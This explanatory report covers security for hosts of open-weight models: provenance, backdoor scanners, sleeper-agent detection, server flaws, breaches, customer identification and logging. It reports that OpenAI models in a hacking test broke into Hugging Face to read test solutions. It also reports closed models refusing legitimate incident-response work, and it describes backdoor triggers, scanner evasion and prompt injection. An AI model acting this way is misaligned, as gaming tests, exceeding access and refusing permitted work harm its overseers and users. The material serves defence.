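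Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and require documentation or a direct check of the files before they call two models related. They also point out that a model's ancestry doesn't show whether a deployment is secure. For a host, the method is most useful for catching false claims about ancestry, as when a supposedly Llama-based model has mostly Qwen neighbours.

### What model cards leave out

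Most of the lineage record has to come from the model card, the documentation page a publisher posts with the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card and 376 had fields about safety. More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation. A card's coverage depended mainly on the habits of the company that wrote it.

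The fields that existed were often of little use. In many cards, developers warned that the model might generate harmful content but didn't explain what they had tested or under what conditions the model failed, so a host could neither repeat the tests nor judge whether they fit its own service. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had influenced theirs through synthetic data, feedback or imitation. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage" problem. A host that doesn't know about such an influence can't tell where a model's refusals came from or whether it also picked up another model's faults.

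The paper proposes a standard safety card that lists the model's heritage first, then the source of its safety training and concrete results from realistic attempts at misuse. One objection is that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost a lot and inform nobody. The paper's answer is that model cards have a more expert audience than privacy notices do. This is a fair answer for a cloud company with a security team, but less so for a small firm running its own copy.

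The other objection, that developers will describe their own models favourably, is harder to dismiss. The paper suggests outside audits and checks by the repositories. Until those exist, a host should treat a model card as a list of claims to test. The survey measured safety coverage largely by counting keywords, which is a rough guide to quality, and it predates GLM-5.3. But a host choosing a model today still has no standard card to rely on.

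### Why behavioural tests can't rule out a backdoor

After identifying the file, the host tests the model's behavior. It can repeat some of the developer's published tests, send harmful requests to see whether the model still refuses them, and try the tasks its customers will need. Large differences from the developer's results may mean the file is damaged, badly compressed or not the model the host expected. These tests catch ordinary faults well because such faults show up in everyday use.

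Testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. One standard example in research is a word that the model reads as five tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, there are about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. The trigger could also be a date, a company's name or a topic of conversation, and the harmful response could look like an innocent mistake.

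Running more tests of the same kind does little to detect a backdoor triggered by a specific phrase. If a model passes 10,000 varied requests, the host can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 similar requests. But the host still doesn't know how the model will respond to a phrase that none of those requests included. Retraining isn't a dependable way to remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so.

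Several demonstrations in 2026, including one Markovic describes, showed that planting a backdoor can be cheap.

### Scanning the weights: Microsoft's February scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built for Microsoft, for detecting backdoors in a model. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that a model with a backdoor often memorizes the examples an attacker used to plant it.

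The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It looks for recurring fragments, then puts each one before ordinary questions and measures whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, whether its output becomes less random, and whether its answer moves away from the normal one. Finally, it tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

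The scanner's test set included 47 models with backdoors and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the 47, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the clean models. The scanner didn't need to find exact triggers because many of the backdoors also responded to fragments of the trigger, which makes the search much easier than the billion-year calculation suggests.

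These are good results for the backdoors the team tested, but a host should be careful about extending them. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. GLM-5.3 is also more than 50 times the size of the largest model in the test. The last step needs a measure of harmful change. The researchers used one for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a host worried about another behaviour would have to design its own.

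Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that they concentrated on fixed triggers, and that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that almost match its trigger. Triggers based on meaning seem harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used a simpler sampling method than the scanner does, so it doesn't measure the scanner's detection rate. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers from a model's internals, already knowing the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

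### The November study

In November, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) introduced the study by Zeng and colleagues on backdoors that someone plants by tampering directly with a finished model. Such a model may not have memorized any telltale examples, so the February scanner might find little. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

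The team prepared 114 tampered models, all variants of three base models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and collected 103 untouched public ones. It gave them one at a time to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked whether each had been altered. The AI systems had two hours per model and could inspect its weights and run it, but had no original to compare it with.

| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
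|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 tampered | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 tampered | 64 (56%) | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (2%) | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were usually right when they flagged a model. They were much less useful for confirming that a model was clean, because GPT-6 Astra never declared one clean and Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 47 of the models that the team had tampered with.

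The researchers then combined the auditors' clues with some of their own to build an automatic detector. They fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 tampered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The test was fairly easy because the tampered models in both groups came from the same three base models and had the same kind of alteration. Zeng and colleagues say they have not shown how well the detector works on other kinds of alteration.

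Backdoored models are probably rare, so the detector's false positives would probably outnumber its correct detections. If a repository scanned 1,000 models and one had a backdoor of this kind, the detector would probably catch it but would also flag about 97 clean models. Someone would have to investigate every flagged model, so the detector is better suited to choosing models for closer examination than to blocking them automatically.

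Comparing a model with its original is more reliable. Fine-tuning and compression change many weights slightly, whereas this kind of tampering changes a few by a lot, which stands out when the host has both files. Microsoft recommends making the comparison before deployment and after every update. Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and stressed the need to know where a model came from. But a comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. To find a defect that the developer introduced, knowingly or not, the host has to rely on scans and behavioural tests.

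### Approval

After these checks, someone has to decide whether to accept what remains unknown. The approval should name the exact file by its hash, because "GLM-5.3" could refer to dozens of different files. It should also list the open risks, such as a missing signature or an unexplained scan result, and state which uses it covers. A model that only summarizes public documents can do less damage than one that runs commands on company machines, so the same evidence might be enough to approve the first but not the second.

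Each new version, change of compression or round of fine-tuning produces a different file, which needs a new approval. Even a perfect record shows only that a named person accepted known risks on a given date. If something goes wrong, the host can still use the record to find out which checks it ran and which other services use the same file.

### What large hosts check, and what they leave to customers

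Many enterprises skip most of this work by taking a model from a large host's catalogue, though the checks they get in return vary. Microsoft lists four checks for its catalogue, covering malware, known and new software vulnerabilities, backdoors, and tampering or corruption in the model's layers. Dang, an executive at the security company HiddenLayer, describes the same process, in which HiddenLayer's scanner examines open models before they join Azure AI's curated collection.

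Microsoft promises the scans only for its "highest-visibility models", not its whole catalogue. In March 2025, a Microsoft employee asked on the company's support forum whether a Hugging Face model listed without a scan was unsafe to use (Ng, 2025, *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*). The backdoor check looks for signs such as code execution and network calls, so it is better suited to finding malicious software in the files than a trigger hidden in the weights. Microsoft doesn't publish detection rates for the check.

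NVIDIA sells open models packaged with the software to run them. It signs each package, publishes a list of its software components, and scans it for known flaws before and after release. It won't publish a package with a serious known flaw unless it also supplies a record explaining the risk. Its promises about the models themselves are less consistent. The company says it signs each model, but its instructions to customers mention signatures only for "a growing set of models". It describes its code and weight audit as periodic reviews of the code and the file-loading methods for known backdoors and vulnerabilities, and doesn't describe searching the weights for unknown ones.

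| Task | Microsoft's catalogue | NVIDIA's packages | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Not among the four listed checks | Packages, and a growing set of models | Verifying it, or recording that there is none |
| Malicious code and known flaws | Scans for the most prominent models | Scans and regular updates | Checking that a scan took place and installing updates |
| Tampered weights | A check of layers for the most prominent models | Signatures, where they exist | Comparison with the original |
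| Behaviour | Not among the four listed checks | Optional filtering software | Tests for the intended use |

Customers who bring their own models have more to do, because they have to turn on the scanning tool Microsoft offers and act on what it finds. The tool checks uploaded models for malware, unsafe operations and exposed passwords or keys.

A customer using a managed endpoint never receives the model file, so it can't hash the file, scan it or compare it with the original. It can only test the model's behaviour, which is the check least able to find a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hosts display a model's provenance and audit status before offering it through a service. Until that is normal practice, a customer can ask the host for the hash of the file it serves, the name of the base model, a list of every change made to it, and the date and result of the last scan.

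## Protecting the servers, the accounts and the tools a model can use

After a host approves a model file, it loads the file onto machines that customers, staff and suppliers can reach. An intruder may find customers' records, passwords to other systems, and expensive chips to use for free. Attackers went after all three in 2026. An intruder gains nothing by stealing the weights, because they are already published.

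### One request through the stack

Suppose an insurance company uses GLM-5.3 through a managed endpoint. An employee asks the model to read a customer's claim, check it against the policy and draft a reply.

The request first reaches the *gateway*, the host's public entry point. The gateway checks the API key, a long password that the insurer's software sends with every request. It should also cap each key's spending, because criminals steal keys to use models or resell access to them, a crime known as LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Google's incident responders, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and $1 million in total at some organizations. A key is less useful to a thief if it expires or works only from the insurer's own network.

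The *scheduler* then picks a machine, which usually processes requests from several customers together to keep its chips busy. The host has to keep those customers' data separate, so each request should carry a label for its account, and every later stage should check that label before it opens a file or returns an answer. A customer with very sensitive records can pay for its own machines.

An *inference server*, a program such as vLLM or SGLang, runs the model on the chosen machine. It needs prompt security updates because it handles text, images and files from strangers. It should have few privileges on the machine and accept connections only from the gateway and any machines it shares the model with. When a model is spread over several machines, the parts of the server communicate over a network, often without a password, so that traffic should stay on a private network.

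*Accelerator memory*, the memory on the AI chips, holds the weights and the intermediate results the server computes for each request. Many servers keep these results for a while so they can reuse them when another request opens with the same text. If customers share the stored results, one may be able to tell from an unusually fast answer that another recently sent the same opening. The host can prevent this by keeping each customer's results separate, which vLLM supports. A company that rents out whole machines also has to wipe their memory and disks between customers.

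*Storage* holds model files, training examples, logs and secrets, meaning the passwords and keys that let software reach other systems. A secrets manager encrypts the secrets, releases each one only to an approved program and records every release. Encryption doesn't protect secrets from an intruder who can use the system that decrypts them. Railway, a platform where developers run their applications, told customers on 21 October that an intruder had probably reached their encrypted secrets and obtained some of them in readable form (Cooper, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). Railway believed the attackers wanted a way into AI hosting companies, so it asked those companies to revoke the keys and told all its customers to replace theirs.

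Finally, the model may use *connected tools*, in this case the insurer's policy database and email. A model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions hidden in a document, so a claim form could contain text telling it to email other people's records. The insurer should assume that the model will sometimes follow such instructions. The insurer can let the model read only the policy in question, let it draft emails but not send them, and require a person to approve any payment. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the model may ignore a rule in its instructions.

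Limits on outgoing traffic protect several of these stages. An inference server rarely needs to contact the wider internet, so the host can block every destination except a short approved list. The list can stop an attacker from sending out a stolen password, which at a few bytes is too small for a cap on traffic volume to block.

### Flaws in the serving software

*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August 2026 that hackers were exploiting a critical flaw in MLflow, a program teams use to track their models. The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, let them make an MLflow server send requests to other machines on its internal network and pass back sensitive information, including cloud credentials. A firewall at the edge of the network does little to stop these requests, because they come from a trusted machine inside it. Besides installing the fix, a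 host can restrict which internal addresses each server may contact.

The programs that run the models have had serious flaws of their own.

| Program | Disclosed | Weakness | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | June 2024 | Anyone able to reach the server could run code on it (CVE-2024-37032) | 0.1.34 |
| vLLM | April 2025 | Unsafe data transfer between machines, with one optional add-on (CVE-2025-32444) | 0.8.5 |
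| vLLM | November 2025 | A customer's malformed input could crash the server and perhaps run code (CVE-2025-62164) | 0.11.1 |
| vLLM | February 2026 | A malicious video could run code, on servers whose models accept video (CVE-2026-22778) | 0.14.1 |

The two most recent vLLM flaws are the most worrying for a managed endpoint because attackers can exploit them through an ordinary request. A private network doesn't stop such requests, so the host depends on updating quickly and giving the inference server few privileges.

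Switching programs is a poor way to avoid such flaws, because developers copy code from one another. In November 2025, the security company Oligo found that an unsafe method of passing internal messages had spread from Meta's Llama Stack to vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. At the time, it considered SGLang's fix incomplete.

Many operators also leave their servers open to everyone. Ollama, a popular tool for running models on personal machines, requires no password by default. In September 2025, Cisco's Talos researchers found more than 1,100 Ollama servers on the open internet, about a fifth of which would accept requests from anyone. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries, nearly half of which advertised that their models could use tools. The second count is higher mainly because it came from 293 days of scanning, whereas Talos took a quick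 sample. Most of these machines run small models, so the counts are weak evidence about hosts of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. But the same mistake on a larger server would give strangers access to a frontier-scale model without any filter or account check.

### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

Many hosts download their models from Hugging Face, so a breach there could affect all of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. The agent uploaded a dataset that exploited two flaws in the dataset-processing software, which let the agent run code on one of the company's machines. It then took control of the machine, collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

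Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried it out during a run of the ExploitGym hacking test. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke in using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they reached the production database and read the solutions.

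Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. An intruder who altered a model might also have changed its published hash.

The intruder got in through two flaws in the dataset software, then spread using credentials it could reach from the compromised machine. A machine that opens strangers' files should hold as few credentials as possible, and none that work elsewhere. Hugging Face fixed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

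The investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions and wanted AI agents to do most of the reading. They first tried closed models from commercial services, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." According to Fortune (2026), a later report from Hugging Face identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

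The team switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect. Running the model locally also kept the log, and the live credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack, though it says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The advice is sound for a company that already has the chips and the staff. A smaller firm could use an open model through a managed endpoint, but it would have to send its attack logs to another company. In either case, the model should run on machines that an intruder in the main network can't reach. The episode is a single case, and Hugging Face's disclosure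 does not compare the accuracy of GLM-5.2's analysis with another model's.

### The Fireworks AI breach, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, published on 9 October, the company reported that the intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs, which customers use to test models, in a limited number of accounts (summarized in David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Those settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets.

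A second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers breached an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, they used that access to run an unauthorized program on those machines, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said tens of thousands of files were involved, some of them containing customer data.

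Fireworks published a much broader account on 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

| | First notice, 9 October | Updated notice, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Misused internal credentials | The same, then a supplier's cloud |
| Stored secrets | Keys and tokens from evaluation jobs | Secrets from a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing records | No sign of access | Accessed, including invoices and balances but no card numbers |
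| Datasets and models | No evidence of access | Some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights |
| Requests and answers | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

Part of the change reflects the second intrusion, which happened after the first notice. But the investigation also found that the first intrusion had gone further than Fireworks knew in early October. Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to models. It has not explained how the group first obtained credentials. The incomplete weights described in the second notice were presumably customers' derivatives.

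杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that Fireworks responded to a security incident by replacing credentials, removing excess privileges, restricting network routes and strengthening its logs. It also suspended batch processing and customers' own uploads and downloads of training datasets, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. Fireworks says that no intruder has got into its customer-facing systems since 25 October and that its main service doesn't store requests by default. That policy didn't protect the secrets, datasets and partial models that customers had stored with Fireworks for other work.

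Three customers have described their incidents, and each points to Fireworks. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

Uber had built a cloud environment for sharing data with Fireworks. On 7 October, someone used the company's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks notified Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connection.

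Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of coding sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the key could only read files, but a few of the records contained passwords and API keys that Cursor had failed to remove. Although these affected fewer than one customer in 10,000, the attacker used them to enter some of Cursor's business software and found another credential there. The attacker used that credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users. The copy was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and up to 5,000 people may have received it.

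Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models and to classify its customers' conversations with Notion AI. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to hold only artificial test data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes how the company disconnected its systems by the next morning anyway and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all. The affected files included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, most of them not labeled with who wrote them.

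Notion was right to act before it knew the full extent of the breach, because a host's first notice may cover only what the host has found so far. A customer should be able to disconnect a host within hours and know in advance which of the customer's keys and files the host holds. Cursor moved all its model requests away from Fireworks and, where it could, restricted credentials to work only from the intended location. Such a restriction might have made the stolen key useless from the start.

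### Who is responsible for each control

Responsibility for a control mostly falls to whoever runs the software or holds the data it protects.

| Control | Compute rental | Managed endpoint | Self-hosting on owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, chips and the software built into them | Rental company | Host | Enterprise |
| Logins and API keys | Rental company for the rental account, customer for access to the model | Host issues and checks keys, customer keeps them safe | Enterprise |
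| Separating tenants | Rental company between customers, customer among its own users | Host | Enterprise, between departments |
| Updating the inference server | Customer | Host | Enterprise |
| Stored secrets | Customer, for everything on its machines | Host protects what it stores, customer chooses what to hand over | Enterprise |
| Outgoing traffic | Customer sets the rules | Host | Enterprise |
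| Tool permissions | Customer | Whoever connects the tools, usually the customer | Enterprise |

An enterprise that runs its own copy on rented machines falls under compute rental, so it depends on the rental company for the buildings and chips but has to do nearly everything else itself. Ready-made machine images, which are disk copies with vLLM already installed, are a common source of confusion. The rental company chose the vLLM version but the customer runs it, so each may expect the other to install updates. The two should agree on who will install them before the machine goes into service.

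A customer using a managed endpoint hands most of the technical work to the provider but still controls what an intruder could find. Fireworks was responsible for its own credentials and its choice of supplier, while Cursor was responsible for the passwords left in its session records. Cursor acknowledges that the incident involved data it shared and credentials it issued.

Official guidance assigns much of this work to the organization deploying the model. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency published in April 2024 with partner agencies from five countries, is for organizations that run AI systems someone else developed. It advises them to:

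- verify model files with signatures or hashes, and keep the originals in a secure place
- run models in hardened containers or virtual machines, behind firewalls that permit only approved traffic
- require authentication on every exposed interface, with phishing-resistant login for administrators
- install updates promptly, and bring in outside experts to test the defences
- watch for unusual inputs, unauthorized changes and attempts to copy data

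These recommendations cover the weaknesses behind both breaches reasonably well, but they are voluntary and predate the breaches by two years. They are also general enough that a host could follow them and still let a supplier's development machine reach customer data.

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, calls an organization that deploys a model within its own infrastructure a "system operator", which describes most hosts. It says operators and developers should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and should assess the risk of each permission. Under the code, an operator that chooses a poorly documented model also has to be able to justify the decision in writing.

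## Identifying customers, keeping logs and watching for misuse

A paying customer can use a hosted model to help write ransomware even if the host has patched every server and protected every key. To stop that customer, or help the police find them later, the host needs to know who they are and keep some record of what they did.

### Login, verified identity and KYC

At a minimum, a host can authenticate the account by checking the API key sent with each request. It can then link all of that account's requests, bill for them and block them together. But the host knows only that the sender has the key. The account may belong to anyone with an email address and a payment card, and the sender may have stolen the key.

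A host that verifies identity confirms that a real person or company is behind each account, for example by checking a passport or company registration. The host can then give investigators a name and has a better chance of recognizing a banned customer who opens a new account.

Full know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking and go beyond confirming a customer's identity. A bank finds out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, compares the names with sanctions lists, asks what the account is for, and monitors whether later activity fits that purpose. For high-risk customers, it may also commission an intelligence report on the owners.

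The difference matters most when a customer is hiding something. A hacking group can set up a shell company with a valid key and a genuine registration certificate. The company would pass the first two checks, and only an investigation of its owners might expose it.

### What each kind of log can reveal

Hosts keep three kinds of record, and people often call all of them "logs".

| Record | Contents | Misuse it can reveal | What it misses |
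|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative logs | Sign-ins, new keys, changes to permissions and settings | A hijacked administrator account, or an insider who turns off monitoring | Everything customers ask the model |
| Usage metadata | Time, account, network address, model, number of tokens | Stolen or resold keys, bulk copying of a model's answers | What the requests were for |
| Stored requests and answers | The text itself | Attack code, attempts to get around refusals, a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps | What the customer did with the answers |

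Suppose an account normally sends 2,000 requests a day from Madrid during office hours, then sends 200,000 overnight from another continent. The metadata alone is enough to suggest a stolen key. But metadata doesn't show what a request is about, so a single short question about growing a dangerous virus looks the same as a harmless question of similar length.

Metadata is also useful as evidence. In a current dispute, the White House has accused Moonshot of covertly training a model on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, a practice called distillation, and Moonshot has denied it. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* predicts that such cases will depend on access logs, account and payment records, and the history of the training data.

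A zero data retention term in a customer's contract removes only the stored requests and answers. The host still needs usage metadata to bill the customer, so it can see some of the customer's activity.

### The case for using compute providers as a checkpoint

The fullest argument for giving hosts this work comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They start from the fact that governments already use private companies to help enforce rules. Airlines check passengers' identities, and banks report suspicious payments. Companies that supply large amounts of computing power could do something similar for AI, in four roles:

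- As *securers*, they protect models and data from theft and sabotage.
- As *record keepers*, they store information about who their customers are and how much computing they use, so that investigators can trace an incident.
- As *verifiers*, they check identities and compare what customers say they are doing with what the machines show.
- As *enforcers*, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

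Heim and colleagues used providers' privacy policies, published research and six interviews with providers to judge how feasible each role was. Record keeping and closing accounts are highly feasible because providers already do both. Identity checks are likely to work if they focus on the largest customers. A provider can probably also tell large-scale training from ordinary use of a finished model, since the two produce different patterns of chip activity and network traffic.

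In one set of experiments they cite, software that analyzed such patterns distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warn that a 5% error rate could still be far too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Without looking at the customer's code or data, a provider cannot tell which model is running, so it can't block one model and allow the rest.

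This argument applies much better to compute rental than to managed endpoints. The paper's definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, though Heim and colleagues add that the same roles could help with those services. The host of a managed endpoint avoids the main technical obstacle because it installed the model itself and every request passes through its software.

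The argument needs some adjustment even for compute rental. Heim and colleagues wanted to find companies building frontier models, which in 2024 meant customers using tens of thousands of chips. There are few such customers, so almost no one else would be checked. But a customer needs only eight chips to run GLM-5.3, and a threshold low enough to include that customer would also include many ordinary businesses. US Executive Order 14110, the paper's main example of a government adopting the idea, is also no longer in force.

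### What the large platforms offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) lists twenty mechanisms regulators could use once a model is running and finds that fifteen already have some commercial version in production. It draws on public documentation, mostly as it stood in May 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, with a lighter survey of Amazon's Bedrock.

One of the fifteen combines account identity with request tracing. All four platforms have it, but Ansari describes it as "not full regulatory KYC". Amazon ties requests to named users and roles within a customer's account. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances.

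Retention periods vary too. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs or get zero data retention. Google's standard monitoring tier has a 90-day retention period, and another tier, for a few advanced models including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, has a 60-day period.

"In production" means only that a company sells the technology, not that it stops a determined attacker. Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve combinations of attacker role and skill. Identity and tracing was adequate against two, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other six. Most of the evidence comes from services for closed models, and Ansari treats privately run open models as a gap in the taxonomy's coverage. The findings therefore show that a large host could keep these records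 for open models, but not that any host does.

### Current terms for open models

The three largest American cloud companies run open models as managed endpoints. Each identifies the customer through an ordinary cloud account, but they differ in what they do with requests.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models whose requests and answers Amazon stores to look for abuse. The list includes OpenAI's closed models and recent versions of Claude Fable but expressly exempts OpenAI's four open-weight models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can also set retention to "none" for its whole organization, and Bedrock then refuses any request to a model that requires storage. AWS may still run automated checks, question customers about suspicious activity and suspend those that don't reply. It may also store and report images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

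Microsoft uses the same system to watch for misuse of every model it sells directly on Azure, including Meta's open Llama models. Filters check requests and answers as they pass through. If other software detects signs of repeated abuse, it may select a sample for review, usually by another AI model and sometimes by authorized staff. Microsoft stores text only for the human reviews. Approved customers can opt out of this, but the automated review may continue. If the automated review finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again.

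Google Cloud turns off prompt logging by default for the open models it hosts, under its zero data retention policy.

| Host | Does it keep requests to open models? | How does a customer get zero data retention? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | Not for abuse detection on OpenAI's open models | By changing a setting |
| Microsoft, models sold directly | Samples that its software flags for human review | By applying, though automated review may continue |
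| Google Cloud | Not by default | It is the default |

At least one specialist host, Fireworks, takes a similar approach and doesn't store requests to its main service by default. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of several compute providers, including the specialists CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda. Such companies typically collected names, contact and payment details, and network addresses, though collecting a name doesn't verify it. Their records could also include government identity documents. The three specialists' policies date from 2022.

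The same platforms set much stricter terms for some closed models. Anyone who uses Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 on Bedrock must let AWS keep their requests and answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them, unless they qualify for an exemption. Google Cloud puts Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in an "Advanced AI" category for which zero data retention may not be possible. These terms don't apply to the open models in the same catalogues.

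Capability explains part of the difference, since Bedrock also allows zero retention for older closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The rest comes from bargaining power. AWS says some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models. Anthropic can insist on this for Fable, but the developer of an open model can't withhold weights it has already published. A platform could therefore keep a month of records for a closed model and none for an open model that reaches similar capability three months later.

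### The June 2026 directive

A US order in June 2026 showed what can happen when a service doesn't know enough about its users. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 was on general release. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and was available to fewer customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

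In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the technique narrow and the results minor, but it complied with the directive by switching off both models for every customer.

Anthropic had little chance of doing anything more precise that evening. An API key, a billing address and a company registration don't reveal anyone's nationality. Even full know-your-customer (KYC) checks on a corporate customer would identify the company's owners but not the citizenship of the employee who typed a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from internal tools, automated agents and other companies' products that call the model in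 the background, rather than from a person logging in.

The government lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and on Fable 5 four days later. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that the damage lasted longer, because customers had learned that a model they depended on could become unavailable overnight. As a result, more enterprises began talking about open models.

An order of the same kind about an open model would affect each host separately. A host that couldn't tell which users the order excluded would have to withdraw the model from all of them, even though the excluded users could still download the weights.

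A host could prepare by asking business customers to keep track of their own users and label each request with the user's group. It could then block one group and keep serving the others. Employers already know much about their staff, so the host wouldn't have to collect thousands of passports. But it would have to trust its customers' labels, and a government might not accept that. Greenberg Traurig similarly advises customers to find out which users and connected tools can reach a frontier model before an order arrives.

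### The July 2026 argument over open weights

A month later, officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models, after Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies published a letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first and 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included the hosts Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten.

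The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace and a developer loses control of a model once it is public. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They also argue that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that more outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can download.

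Many of the signatories make money from open models, but evidence supports their point about defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating its break-in that same month, closed models refused to read the attack logs, while an open one read them. A host that blocked every request about hacking would recreate this problem. To avoid it, a host could verify the identity of security teams and relax its filters for them. Anthropic already has a Cyber Verification Program for some of its closed models.

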